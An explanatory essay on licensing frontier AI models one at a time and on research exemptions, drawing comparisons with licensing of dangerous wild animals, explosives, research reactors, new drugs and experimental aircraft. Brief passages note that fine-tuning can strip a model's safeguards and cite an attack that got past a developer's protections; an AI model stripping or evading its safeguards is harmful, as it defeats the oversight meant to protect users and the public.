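# Licensing High-Capability AI Models One at a Time, and the Exemptions for Research and Testing

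## What it means to license a single AI system

A per-system licence is a public authority's permission for one named AI model. Depending on the law, a company may need a licence before it trains, uses or releases the model, and approval of one model does not cover the next. Governments already regulate new vaccines in roughly this way. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI developers have proposed similar licensing for frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

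Under per-system licensing, a developer needs the authority's approval before it releases each new model, whereas under ordinary law it chooses the release date itself. The developer submits evidence about that particular model, and the authority may approve the release, approve it with conditions, or refuse. A developer that releases the model without approval breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

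*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, open to review in court, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. Permits fall between exempting an activity from the need for permission and prohibiting it outright. A general permit covers a whole class of activity, which people may carry on until the agency objects. If an activity requires a specific permit, it stays illegal until the agency has reviewed and approved the individual case. A licence for a single AI system is a specific permit. Specific permits require more time and money from both sides, and Biber and Ruhl think they are worth the effort only where the risks or benefits of an activity are large enough for case-by-case decisions to make a real difference.

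### Who can say no, and when

People often confuse licensing with several milder alternatives. The easiest way to tell them apart is by who can stop a model, and when.

| Instrument | What happens | Who can say no | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer applies and an authority judges the case | The authority | Before the act |
| Registration | The developer tells an authority that the model exists | Nobody, if the entry is complete | Never, though the duty to register may fall before release |
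| Disclosure | The developer publishes facts about the model | Customers, by staying away | Once they have read them |
| Certification | A certifier checks the model or company against a standard, usually at the developer's request | The certifier can withhold its mark, but the developer may release anyway | Before or after release |
| Audit | An outsider examines the model or the company and reports | Nobody, unless another rule gives the report force | At any time |
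| Liability | An injured person sues | A court | After the harm |

A requirement's name is a poor guide to whether it works as a licence. Biber and Ruhl point out that the US Administrative Procedure Act counts registrations and even statutory exemptions as forms of "license". Guha, Lawrence and colleagues give the example of pesticides in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. US law uses the term "registering" a pesticide, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it, so the registration works as a licence.

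A registry can also be strictly enforced without being a licence. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed requiring developers to enter frontier models in a national register before deploying them. Companies that failed to register would be fined a percentage of their turnover, and businesses using a model would have to check that it was registered. But the proposal deliberately leaves out licensing and mandatory safety standards, so an official who received a complete and truthful entry for an alarming model would have no grounds to reject it. European chemicals law, which McKernon and colleagues use as a comparison, combines registration and licensing. Suppliers must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and they need special authorisation for substances of high concern.

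Voluntary review is not a licence by the definition above, because it gives officials no legal power of refusal, but it can still change what a company does. The US government has developed a voluntary framework under which officials may get access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company made "many changes" during talks with US officials before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models. He did not say what the changes were.

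Liability is perhaps the most serious rival to licensing. The prospect of a ruinous judgment can make a company careful before anyone is hurt, but the company still decides how much risk to take, and a court judges that decision only afterwards. Supporters of licensing think this is the wrong order when the possible harm is very large. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, make a similar point about authorities' fines for breaking safety rules, which penalise a breach that has already happened, while a licence is a way to prevent it. They think only the highest-risk AI activities warrant licences, and only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

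### Models, weights and copies

The authority would be approving a model, which is physically a very large set of numbers and a program that computes with them. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how one is made. The developer first secures a cluster of specialised chips, often thousands of them and often rented. It then sets up a model whose numbers are random and which can do nothing useful. During training, the computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers little by little, until the model can write software or pass a bar exam. The learned numbers are called the model's weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and laws often use it to identify the largest models, with thresholds such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

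Weights are a file, and a file can be copied. Each copy works as well as the original, and whoever has one, along with enough chips, can run the model. So it matters a great deal how a developer puts a model to use:

- In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for real work, before any release or without one.
- In release through an interface (a chat website, or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model), outsiders use the model but the weights stay on the developer's machines or its partner's.
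- In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Smith's example is Meta's Llama.

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, explained that OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and offered access through its own services partly so that it could monitor and respond to misuse. A licensing authority that regrets approving a release through such a service can order the company to switch it off. The authority has no comparable remedy for openly released weights, because other people already have copies.

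One more term causes trouble for the whole idea of approving "a" model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised body of data, and it changes the weights. Developers also update their models often, to fix faults or to keep up with a changing world. Guha and colleagues ask when an update becomes so substantial that the developer has to apply again. They also note that a model can gain abilities after release from better prompting or from a connection to other software, neither of which touches the weights at all. An authority could therefore approve one set of weights, see those same weights on sale a year later, and be looking at a product with abilities that nobody had tested. (Strictly speaking, the "system" is the model together with the software and safeguards around it. Many proposals slide between the two words. The licence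 discussed here attaches to the model.)

### What a licence can attach to

Existing licences attach to at least five different sorts of thing, and the choice settles what the holder may change without asking again.

A licence can attach to a person, such as a lawyer who has passed the exams and character checks and may then take on any number of clients. It can attach to a place, as when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises a company to operate a particular waste disposal site. It can attach to an activity, such as a US export licence that permits one transaction, so the next shipment may need another. It can attach to a design, as when the Food and Drug Administration reviews a vaccine, its trials and its manufacturer, then issues a licence that covers many doses of the same product. Or it can attach to a single item, such as an experimental aircraft that needs its own certificate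 before anyone may fly it.

A per-system licence falls between a licence for a design and a licence for an individual item. With ordinary goods, an item can differ from its design, since the thousandth aircraft off the line may have a fault that the prototype lacked. Exact copies of a model do not vary like this, so an authority that approves a set of weights has in effect approved every exact copy. The licence therefore works like one for a design, even though the authority examined a particular file.

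This works only for a finished model, because before training there is no model to examine. A licence to train can only cover a planned activity, in which a particular company carries out a particular training run on specified chips with specified precautions. In Smith's example, one model might require several kinds of licence. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing hardware, would hold a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a frontier model in one of them, and for a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith adds that a legislature could instead require a licence only for deployment, but refuse it to any developer that had trained the model insecurely. The developer would then risk paying for training and being refused a licence afterwards.

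Other proposals license the company. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which Guha and colleagues discuss, would have required dominant technology platforms, including generative AI platforms, to hold a licence to operate. A company with such an entity licence could release new models without separate approval for each, and some scholars prefer this approach for that reason.

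### Why a licence creates a research exemption

Before an authority can decide whether to license a model, it needs to know what the model can do, and the main way to find out is to run it. If the law forbids running any unlicensed model, nobody can lawfully produce the evidence for the application. The law therefore has to allow some unlicensed use, and it does so through the research exemption.

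Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before its public release. Outside experts tested it for false statements, hateful content and information about weapons, and the Alignment Research Center examined whether it could carry out certain actions on its own.

How much research and testing needs an exemption depends on what the law bans. If the licence covers only release to the public, the developer's own tests need no exemption, though the law must still specify whether giving outside testers access to the model counts as release. If the licence covers internal use or training, the exemption must be explicit, and its wording matters. Anderljung and colleagues observed that before a wide release, developers often deploy a model on a smaller scale, have crowdworkers test it and use it internally, which blurs the line between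 development and deployment. They also imagined a developer that never releases its model and instead uses it to produce intellectual property, which it sells by other means. Such a company could describe nearly everything it does with the model as research.

Biber and Ruhl distinguish exemptions from general permits. An exemption is a safe harbour, meaning that the agency cannot single out a project and bring it back under regulation as long as the project meets the exemption's terms. A general permit for testing would let the same work proceed with little paperwork, so it would look almost identical to an exemption while the tests go well. But under a general permit, the agency could attach conditions, ask for information and withdraw permission in a particular case.

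The United States does not exempt experimental aircraft from needing permission to fly. They need a special certificate for test flights and operate under special restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI because test flights are dangerous even though they are research, and they expected developing frontier models to also create significant risks.

### Where the proposals came from

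The current proposals date largely from 2023. On 19 April, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that he worried about AI-assisted cyber and biological weapons and the theft of American models. "I think we need a licensing regime," he said, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, and he wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability. His written statement for the same hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), recommended the milder measure of registration, under which companies would report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models to the government. It suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights).

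Altman's testimony on 16 May was similarly ambiguous. In writing, he suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. In person, he went further and said he would create a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

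The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July and distinguished deployment licences from development licences, a distinction later writers have relied on. A deployment licence would allow a developer to release a model widely once it had shown compliance with safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would come earlier and would cover matters such as protection against theft and a risk assessment before the training run. The reason for having both was that a model can be stolen or leaked before its release, and may have large effects inside the company first. In a summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at the time, a weaker commitment to licensing than critics sometimes assume. They also acknowledged that some co-authors worked for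 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and called suspicion on that account healthy.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley brought the idea closer to legislation with a framework announced, according to Inside Privacy, on 8 September. The one-page text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal calls for an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The proposal is a hybrid of licensing models and licensing companies. Companies would register information about their models, but the conditions for a licence concern the company's programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework covers disclosure and liability under separate headings, as additions to the licence.

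Industry support did not last. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring the government to approve models in advance would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this new position with his earlier testimony. Axios reported that by September 2026 he was calling the voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". The US government also issued export-licence orders for particular models that year.

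## How the law licenses dangerous animals, explosives, drugs and aircraft

Governments already license other hazardous things, and each time they have had to decide what the licence would cover and how to treat people who needed the hazard for research. In Britain, anyone who wants to keep a macaque at home needs a licence from the local council, while a laboratory that experiments on macaques needs separate licences from the Home Office. A British chemist can make up to 100 grams of explosive for an experiment without a manufacturing licence. An American drug company may test an unapproved drug on people only after notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waiting 30 days.

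### Keeping a dangerous wild animal

Parliament passed the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 after it became fashionable to keep lions and tigers as pets. Lord Chelwood told the House of Lords that private keeping should become "a wholly exceptional circumstance", according to Lowther's *The welfare gap* (2010). The Act forbids anyone to keep a dangerous wild animal without a licence from the local authority, usually the district or borough council.

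The Act requires a licence only for animals that its schedule lists by scientific name, and it does not define "dangerous". The list includes tigers, gorillas, crocodiles, cobras and widow spiders, but also the aardvark and the red panda. How tame or fierce an animal is does not affect whether it needs a licence.

Officials have struggled to say what belongs on the list. Lowther writes that in the early 1980s they asked whether an animal's bite or scratch was worse than a feral tomcat's, its butt or kick worse than a domestic goat's or horse's, and its sting worse than two wasp stings. None of these comparisons entered the statute. Squirrel monkeys joined the list in 1984, after an MP described attacks by monkeys that photographers were using as props. The government removed them in 2007 because it no longer thought them dangerous.

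Lists also go out of date. The schedule places saki and uacari monkeys in a family that zoologists no longer put them in. *Private Keeping of Dangerous Wild Animals in Great Britain* (Draper, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law may therefore no longer cover at least 25 species, although nobody decided they were safe. Large constrictor snakes have never been on the list, although official zoo standards put pythons and boas over three metres long in the highest risk category.

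The law has a separate rule for crossbreeds. A savannah cat is a cross between a domestic cat and a serval, a long-legged African wild cat. Keeping a first-generation savannah cat requires a licence, but if that cat breeds with a domestic cat, keeping the kittens does not. Born Free's *50 years on* (2026) objects that later generations can still have significant wild traits. Born Free campaigns against keeping wild animals as pets, but its description of the rule matches the schedule.

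### What the council checks

An applicant for a licence must be at least 18 and must tell the council which species they want to keep, how many of each, and where. The council may grant the licence only if it is satisfied on a series of points:

- The licence would not be against the public interest on grounds such as safety or nuisance.
- The applicant is a suitable person (the Act does not define "suitable").
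- The accommodation will prevent escape and suits the animals, with room for exercise.
- The animals will have proper food and regular visits, and the keeper has taken precautions against fire and disease.

A vet chosen by the council must also inspect the premises and report. The council may refuse a licence even if the applicant passes every test, and the applicant can then appeal to a magistrates' court (in Scotland, to the sheriff).

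If the council grants the licence, the Act requires it to attach conditions specifying who may keep the animals and where, whether the animals may leave the premises, and which species and how many of each are allowed. The keeper must also hold insurance, on terms that satisfy the council, against any damage the animals cause. A keeper who breaks a condition commits an offence, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable care. The only criminal penalty under the Act is a fine, but the council can also seize an animal kept without a licence or in breach of a condition, and can destroy it without paying compensation.

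In England and Wales, a licence to keep a dangerous wild animal lasts two years. It used to last one year at most. In 2009 the government proposed going further than this extension by letting councils skip the inspection for some renewals. A House of Lords committee objected, so the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) asked councils for their views. Most of the 61 that replied thought the change could lead to no inspections at all, because other mandatory duties would take priority. Defra dropped the idea, according to its statement on *The Legislative Reform (Dangerous Wild Animals) (Licensing) Order 2010*.

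### A licence for a keeper and a collection

A licence under the Act allows a keeper to hold certain kinds of animal, up to certain numbers, at certain premises. The Act does not require the licence to identify individual animals, so a keeper with a licence for two servals could apparently replace one that died without applying again.

Many licences for dangerous animals cover a whole collection. In March 2020 Draper and colleagues asked all 371 licensing authorities in Great Britain for their records, and 364 replied. These authorities had licensed 210 keepers, who held 3,950 animals. Only 32 keepers had a licence for a single animal. Half of the 210 had five or more animals, and the largest collection had 410. Fourteen keepers held a total of 1,034 wild boar, presumably on farms in most cases. Nearly all councils charged a flat fee however many animals the licence covered. The average cost,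 including the vet's inspection, was about £630.

Some councils did not know which species they had licensed. The Act forbids a council to grant a licence unless the application names the species, yet a fifth of the licences included at least one animal with no species recorded. One council had recorded "10 venomous snakes" and could not give any more detail when the researchers asked. This matters in an emergency because treatment for a snakebite can depend on the species.

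### The places that section 5 exempts

Section 5 of the Act exempts zoos, circuses, pet shops and scientific establishments from the licence requirement, although Wales removed circuses from the list in 2020. The exemption depends on where the animal is kept rather than why, so somebody who studies snake venom in a spare bedroom needs a licence, but an exempt laboratory doesn't need one for a cobra even if the cobra isn't used for research.

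Defra justified the exemptions by saying that these establishments "are all regulated under their own legislation". East Devon District Council's *Keeping a dangerous wild animal* similarly tells applicants that zoos, pet shops and circuses "need a different form of licence". These other laws have varied a great deal in how well they substitute for a dangerous wild animal licence.

Zoos come under the Zoo Licensing Act 1981, which is stricter than the law for private keepers. *A Comparison of the Welfare Standards Afforded to Wild Animals* (Osuch, Jayson and Lewis, 2023) notes that inspectors must visit a licensed zoo at least once a year, and that the larger periodic inspections include specialists from a national list. Inspectors may therefore see a lion every year in a zoo but every two years in a private enclosure. Section 5 of the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, which covers private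 keepers, also exempts zoos that do not currently need a zoo licence, so an exempt zoo does not always hold another licence.

Pet shops need a licence to sell animals, under 2018 regulations in England, 2021 regulations in Scotland and the Pet Animals Act 1951 in Wales.

Circuses were regulated much more lightly. For much of the time the Act has been in force, the main other control was the Performing Animals (Regulation) Act 1925, under which a trainer or exhibitor registered once, with no inspection or renewal. A court could intervene only after someone had proved cruelty. Lowther describes a 2000 case in which the Court of Appeal held that circus owners did not need a dangerous-animal licence even while the animals were in winter quarters and not performing. So a circus could keep dangerous animals away from any audience for months under less supervision than a private owner. England has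 banned wild animals from travelling circuses since January 2020.

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers laboratories. An establishment that carries out regulated procedures on animals, or breeds them for that purpose, needs a licence from the Secretary of State for a specified place. The licence must also name people responsible for the animals' welfare, veterinary advice, information about the species, staff training, and compliance with the licence. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The licence has no expiry date, but the Secretary of State can revoke it.

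The University of Leeds tells its researchers that work which may cause an animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm is unlawful without separate licences for the establishment, the project and the person who does the work. The standard *Conditions in section 2C licences* require the establishment to use alternatives to animals where possible, use fewer animals and cause them less suffering, principles known as replacement, reduction and refinement. The establishment must also keep a register of people competent to kill the animals.

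This is far more paperwork than a private keeper faces, but most of it is meant to protect the animals, whereas the dangerous-animals law mainly protects the public. The sections on establishment licences do not require insurance, which is compulsory for private keepers. The two Acts also leave a small gap. The laboratory law defines protected animals as living vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives), so it does not cover a venomous scorpion. A scorpion kept in a licensed laboratory is also exempt from the dangerous-animals law, though general workplace safety law would still apply.

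### How many keepers ignore the law

Nobody knows how many dangerous animals people in Britain keep without a licence, and there is no central register even of the licensed ones. A study the government published in 2001 found "compelling circumstantial evidence" of significant non-compliance, in Defra's words. Keepers complained that the list included harmless animals and that fees varied widely between councils. The study also reported hearsay that some councils refused every application, which would give residents a reason not to apply.

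Draper and colleagues had no evidence on whether compliance had improved since then, but they thought online sales had made it easier to buy small reptiles and invertebrates and keep them out of sight. They also found that councils with current licences charged a median fee of £250, compared with £301 at councils without any. High fees may deter people from keeping such animals, or only from telling the council about them, and these figures don't show which.

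*UK's nation of animal lovers is unknowingly fuelling wildlife trafficking* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 620 owners of wild pets, commissioned by the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW), a campaigning charity. More than half did not know whether their pets needed a licence, and 84% of those who knew they needed one did not have it. The survey suggests that exotic-pet owners know and care little about licensing. But IFAW's *Behind closed doors* shows that the respondents mostly kept fish, followed by reptiles and birds, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people keep dangerous animals without a licence.

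The latest count of licensed animals is lower than the 2020 count. Vet Times (2026) reported more than 2,270 animals at 154 addresses, including some whose owners were still applying for licences. But the total depends heavily on a few farms. Between 2000 and 2020, the number of licensed farm animals in England and Wales fell by 85%, while the number of other licensed animals rose by 59%.

The 2001 study found no reports of serious injuries to the public since the Act came into force. That is encouraging, but serious attacks by escaped animals might have been rare even without the Act, and the study had no comparison case without it.

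### Explosives and research reactors

Under Britain's Explosives Regulations 2014, a person generally needs one licence to manufacture explosives and another to store them. Each licence covers an operator at a particular site and limits the type and quantity of explosives allowed there. The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, licenses most factories and the largest stores, while police forces and local authorities license smaller ones. The applicant must show that the site is suitable, which largely means far enough from houses, roads and other buildings. The required distance depends on the type of explosive and increases with the quantity. Many explosives can be acquired only with a certificate from the police, who check the applicant's background.

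Under the research exemption, no licence is needed to manufacture explosives for laboratory analysis, testing, demonstration or experimentation, provided that no more than 100 grams are in production at any one time and the product is not for practical use or sale. The quantity limit is the main safeguard. Officials do not have to judge whether an experiment is good science, because 100 grams of explosive can maim the experimenter but is unlikely to level the surrounding buildings.

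Even then, the experimenter must take appropriate measures to prevent a fire or explosion and to protect people from its effects. Keeping the explosive afterwards falls under the storage rules, which have their own exemptions. Under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, it is also a crime to make or possess explosives in suspicious circumstances unless the person can show a lawful object. In *R v Copeland* (2020), the UK Supreme Court accepted that experimenting out of curiosity, for one's own education, can be a lawful object. British law therefore gives some protection even to amateur research, though the amateur may have to justify it to a jury.

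Nuclear reactors get no comparable exemption for small experiments. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a licence for research reactors as well as power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor for a specific site after examining its design, fuel, safety arrangements and the qualifications of the company or university that will run it. The people who operate the controls also need individual licences.

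Research reactors are regulated more lightly. The Act directs the Commission to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that safety and security allow, so that "widespread and diverse" research is possible. To separate research reactors from commercial ones, a 2019 amendment lets the operator of a reactor with a research licence recover no more than 75% of its annual costs by selling energy and services other than research, education and training, and no more than 50% by selling energy alone. Without a limit, a company could run a commercial power plant under the lighter research licence.

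In one large exception to its authority, the Commission generally does not license reactors that the Department of Energy builds for its own research, or that contractors run for the department at government sites. The department authorises and supervises these reactors itself, so the agency overseeing the research also wants it to succeed.

### New drugs and the right to test them

In the United States, the FDA approves each drug product individually. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has approved an application for it. The application describes the drug's ingredients, manufacture, proposed label and study results. The company must show that the drug is safe for the uses on the label and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. FDA staff review the data and can inspect the factories and trial sites.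 One approval covers every pill the company makes in the approved way, but the company needs further approval for a new use or a major change in manufacturing.

The law grew out of disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, describes one from 1937, when the firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. The firm had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to object.

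The next disaster showed that the research exemption could let a drug cause harm even though it had never been licensed. In 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it. But the law then let companies supply unapproved drugs to doctors for investigation without first telling the FDA. Richardson-Merrell had sent more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, many of whom kept poor records of who took them. *Certified Safe* reports 17 American births with abnormalities caused by thalidomide. Some of the mothers had received the drug through this supposed research, and others had obtained it abroad.

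Congress tightened both the approval and the exemption in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and the FDA soon required notice before any trial on people. The modern exemption works in stages:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory, usually including on animals. This needs no permission from the FDA if the company labels the drug as unfit for human use and follows some other rules.
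2. It sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. This contains the early results, details of how the company makes the drug, the plan for the trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it.
3. It waits 30 days. If the FDA does not object within that time, the trial may begin. If the agency sees an unreasonable risk or lacks the information to judge, it can impose a "clinical hold", which stops the trial until the company has dealt with the problem.
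4. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the trial, and the participants must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency research.
5. The trials then grow. Phase 1 typically gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people to learn about its safety and dosage. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 may include several thousand.

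A trial can therefore go ahead if the FDA does not respond within 30 days, but a drug cannot go on sale until the agency approves it. In exchange, the company must tell the FDA within seven days about any unexpected, life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and within 15 days about other serious unexpected reactions. It may not advertise the drug as safe or effective, and it normally needs the FDA's permission to charge for it. The FDA can also stop a trial after it has started.

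These rules make it hard to disguise sales as research, but they do not make trials safe. In the first stage especially, people take a drug whose effects on humans are unknown, and researchers limit the risk by starting with low doses in a few people and watching them closely.

### Aircraft, by design and one at a time

American aviation law requires one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for each aircraft built to that design. To obtain a type certificate, which covers the design, the manufacturer uses drawings, calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the agency's safety standards. A production certificate then allows a factory to build copies, once the manufacturer has shown that it can build them consistently. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches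 the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

The FAA delegates much of the checking to qualified people inside the manufacturers, because they know the aircraft best and the agency could not employ enough engineers. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. The FAA approved it as an amendment to a 1967 type certificate, although the aircraft had a new automatic flight-control function that could act on the readings of a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

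*Certified Safe* treats aircraft certification as a model of success, citing a figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure is out of date, because a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Neither number measures the effect of certification alone, since safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control.

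A new aircraft design must fly before anyone can show that it is safe, so the FAA issues a special certificate for experimental aircraft. The certificate covers research and development, test flights to show that a design complies with the rules, crew training, air racing and amateur-built aircraft. An applicant planning an experiment describes the aircraft and the purpose of the experiment, estimates how many flights or how much time the work will take, and identifies where the flights will happen. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and add any limits it thinks necessary to protect the public.

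An experimental aircraft does not have to meet the full design standards, but its use is strictly limited. It generally has to stay in an assigned test area until the operator has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous characteristics. The pilot must tell anyone on board that the aircraft is experimental. It may not carry passengers or cargo for pay, and it normally has to avoid densely populated areas. The FAA thus lets engineers take risks with a prototype while trying to keep other people away from it.

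### The licences and exemptions compared

Exempt work in these fields is usually controlled in some other way. It often requires another licence or a special certificate, and sometimes notice and a waiting period. Small explosives experiments are subject to a quantity limit and general safety duties. The old circus exemption is the clearest example of an inadequate alternative control.

| Regime | Unit licensed | Evidence required | Research exemption | Conditions that replace the licence |
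|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous animals (Britain) | A keeper, for stated species and numbers at stated premises | Suitable keeper, secure housing, vet's report | Places with a scientific establishment licence | Home Office licences for the establishment, project and person |
| Explosives (Britain) | An operator at a site, with limits on type and quantity | Suitable site, safe distances, fit applicant | Manufacture of up to 100 grams at a time for experiments | No practical use or sale; general safety duties; criminal law |
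| Research reactors (US) | One reactor at one place | Safe design, qualified operator | None from the licence itself, except for most Department of Energy reactors | Lighter regulation and a limit on commercial income; the department supervises its own reactors |
| Drugs (US) | One company's drug product, for stated uses | Safety, effectiveness, sound manufacture | Trials under an IND | Notice, 30-day wait, ethics review, consent, staged trials, injury reports |
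| Aircraft (US) | The design, and then each aircraft | Tests of the design; a check that each aircraft matches it | Experimental certificate in place of the standard one | Stated purpose, assigned test area, no paying passengers or cargo |

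## Whether these licences can be carried over to an AI model

A council that licenses a tiger relies on facts about tigers that the law never has to spell out. The animal in the cage is the one on the form, it will still be a tiger next year, and people already know what tigers can do. The argument for licensing AI models in the same way needs similar facts about models. It rests on five premises:

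1. Officials can identify the thing that the licence covers.
2. It stays much the same after they have inspected it.
3. They can judge how dangerous it is, either from its kind or by testing it.
4. The licence holder can confine it.
5. A known person or company keeps it and answers for what it does.

If all five premises are true of a model, an authority could license it much as a council licenses the keeping of a tiger. Licensing could still work if one premise were false, because some of the older licences work without one of them. Approved drugs, for example, are not confined, so the law relies on prescriptions, labels and reports of side effects instead. A licensing law for AI models would likewise need a substitute for any premise that fails.

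### One licence and a thousand copies

A model is in one way easier to identify than a tiger. A computer can reduce the file of weights to a hash, a short string of characters that in practice no file with different contents will share. An official who has the approved model's hash can check quickly, and with little computing power, whether another file is identical.

The hash changes if even one weight does. Developers often store a model's weights less precisely so that it will run on cheaper chips. This gives the file a new hash, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. Fine-tuning also produces a new hash, and it may change the model's behaviour a little or a great deal. An official can't work out from the hash how much the behaviour has changed.

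Suppose an authority has licensed a model. The developer runs 1,000 copies of it and keeps ten fine-tuned versions in one data centre, and a stranger has a leaked copy of the original weights. What the licence covers depends on which of the older rules the authority has borrowed.

| Rule | The 1,000 running copies | The ten fine-tuned versions | The leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous animals | Covered, if the licence names the model and the data centre and allows at least 1,000 | Covered only if they count as the same "species" and fit within the permitted number | Not covered; the stranger is an unlicensed keeper |
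| Explosives | Covered, up to the quantity limit for the site | Making them needs a manufacturing licence, and keeping them must fit the types and quantities allowed in storage | Not covered; the stranger has no licence for any site |
| Aircraft design | One design approval covers them all, with a check that each copy matches | Each major change needs further approval | It matches the approved design but has no certificate of its own |

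A limit on numbers makes sense for servals, since each one needs space and can escape, but it makes much less sense for copies of a model. A developer starts and stops copies from minute to minute as demand changes, and a single copy can serve many users at once. Numbers do matter in one respect, because 1,000 copies looking for security flaws will do far more work than one. A limit on the computing power devoted to the model, similar to the weight limits for explosives, would account for this better.

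The rule for crossbreeds is a worse fit. It exempts later-generation savannah cats on the assumption that each generation is less wild. A fine-tuned model may be more dangerous than the original, because it usually keeps most of what the original learned and the extra training can remove its safeguards. *Certified Safe* cites an attack that got past a developer's protections even though the attackers had access only through the developer's own service.

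The aircraft rule is best suited to handling copies and versions. Checking that each copy matches the design would take almost no effort, and the rule already separates major changes from minor ones. The authority could manage ten applications for further approval, but a popular model can have thousands of fine-tuned versions, so it would have to decide which ones to review and let most through without a review.

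None of the three rules authorises the stranger to run the leaked copy, but officials can do less about a stolen model than about stolen dynamite. A stock check can reveal that dynamite is missing, and the thief can set it off only once. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not reveal the theft, and the thief can run the copy indefinitely and share it with other people.

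### New tools for an approved model

Unlike a tiger, an AI model can gain new abilities soon after it passes inspection because someone has written better software. When the authority tests the model, it may only be able to answer questions in text. If a customer then connects it to an email account, a web browser and a company's payment system, the same model, with unchanged weights, can send messages and spend money.

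Regulators of medical devices have faced a milder form of this problem. The FDA approved its first device with machine learning in 1995 and had approved over 500 by October 2022. Developers often update these systems. Guha and colleagues explain that a system may also perform worse when a hospital uses it on different patients. The weights are then unchanged, but the approval rests on evidence about other people.

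The FDA has therefore explored "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future updates in its original application and the approval covers them in advance. The version that Guha and colleagues discuss allowed limited updates over time, but the manufacturer could not move the device to a new setting or group of patients without going back to the FDA. They doubt the approach would suit frontier models, which have far broader uses than a medical device.

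An authority could still borrow part of this approach by approving a model for use with stated tools and requiring a new review before the developer adds others. This would work reasonably well for the developer's own products. It would be harder to apply to outside companies that build software around the model, because the developer sees their requests but may not know what their software does with the answers. The authority would do better to assume that customers will connect the model to the best tools they can get. It could test the model with those tools and repeat the tests as better tools appear.

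Certified Safe also proposes letting the authority recall an approved model, because new behaviour may emerge once many more people are using it. It cites the FAA, which grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 until inspectors had checked them. A recall power makes the second premise less important, since the authority can correct its decision after the product changes. However, a recall works only if the developer still controls the model.

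### Measuring the danger

Councils can judge well enough how dangerous a tiger is from its species, so they do not test the individual animal. Florida goes further and sorts wild animals into classes. Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* reports that the state bans keeping a tiger or a chimpanzee as a personal pet, requires a $140 annual permit for a bobcat, and requires a free permit for a raccoon. The system works because bobcats are much alike and people have lived near them for a long time.

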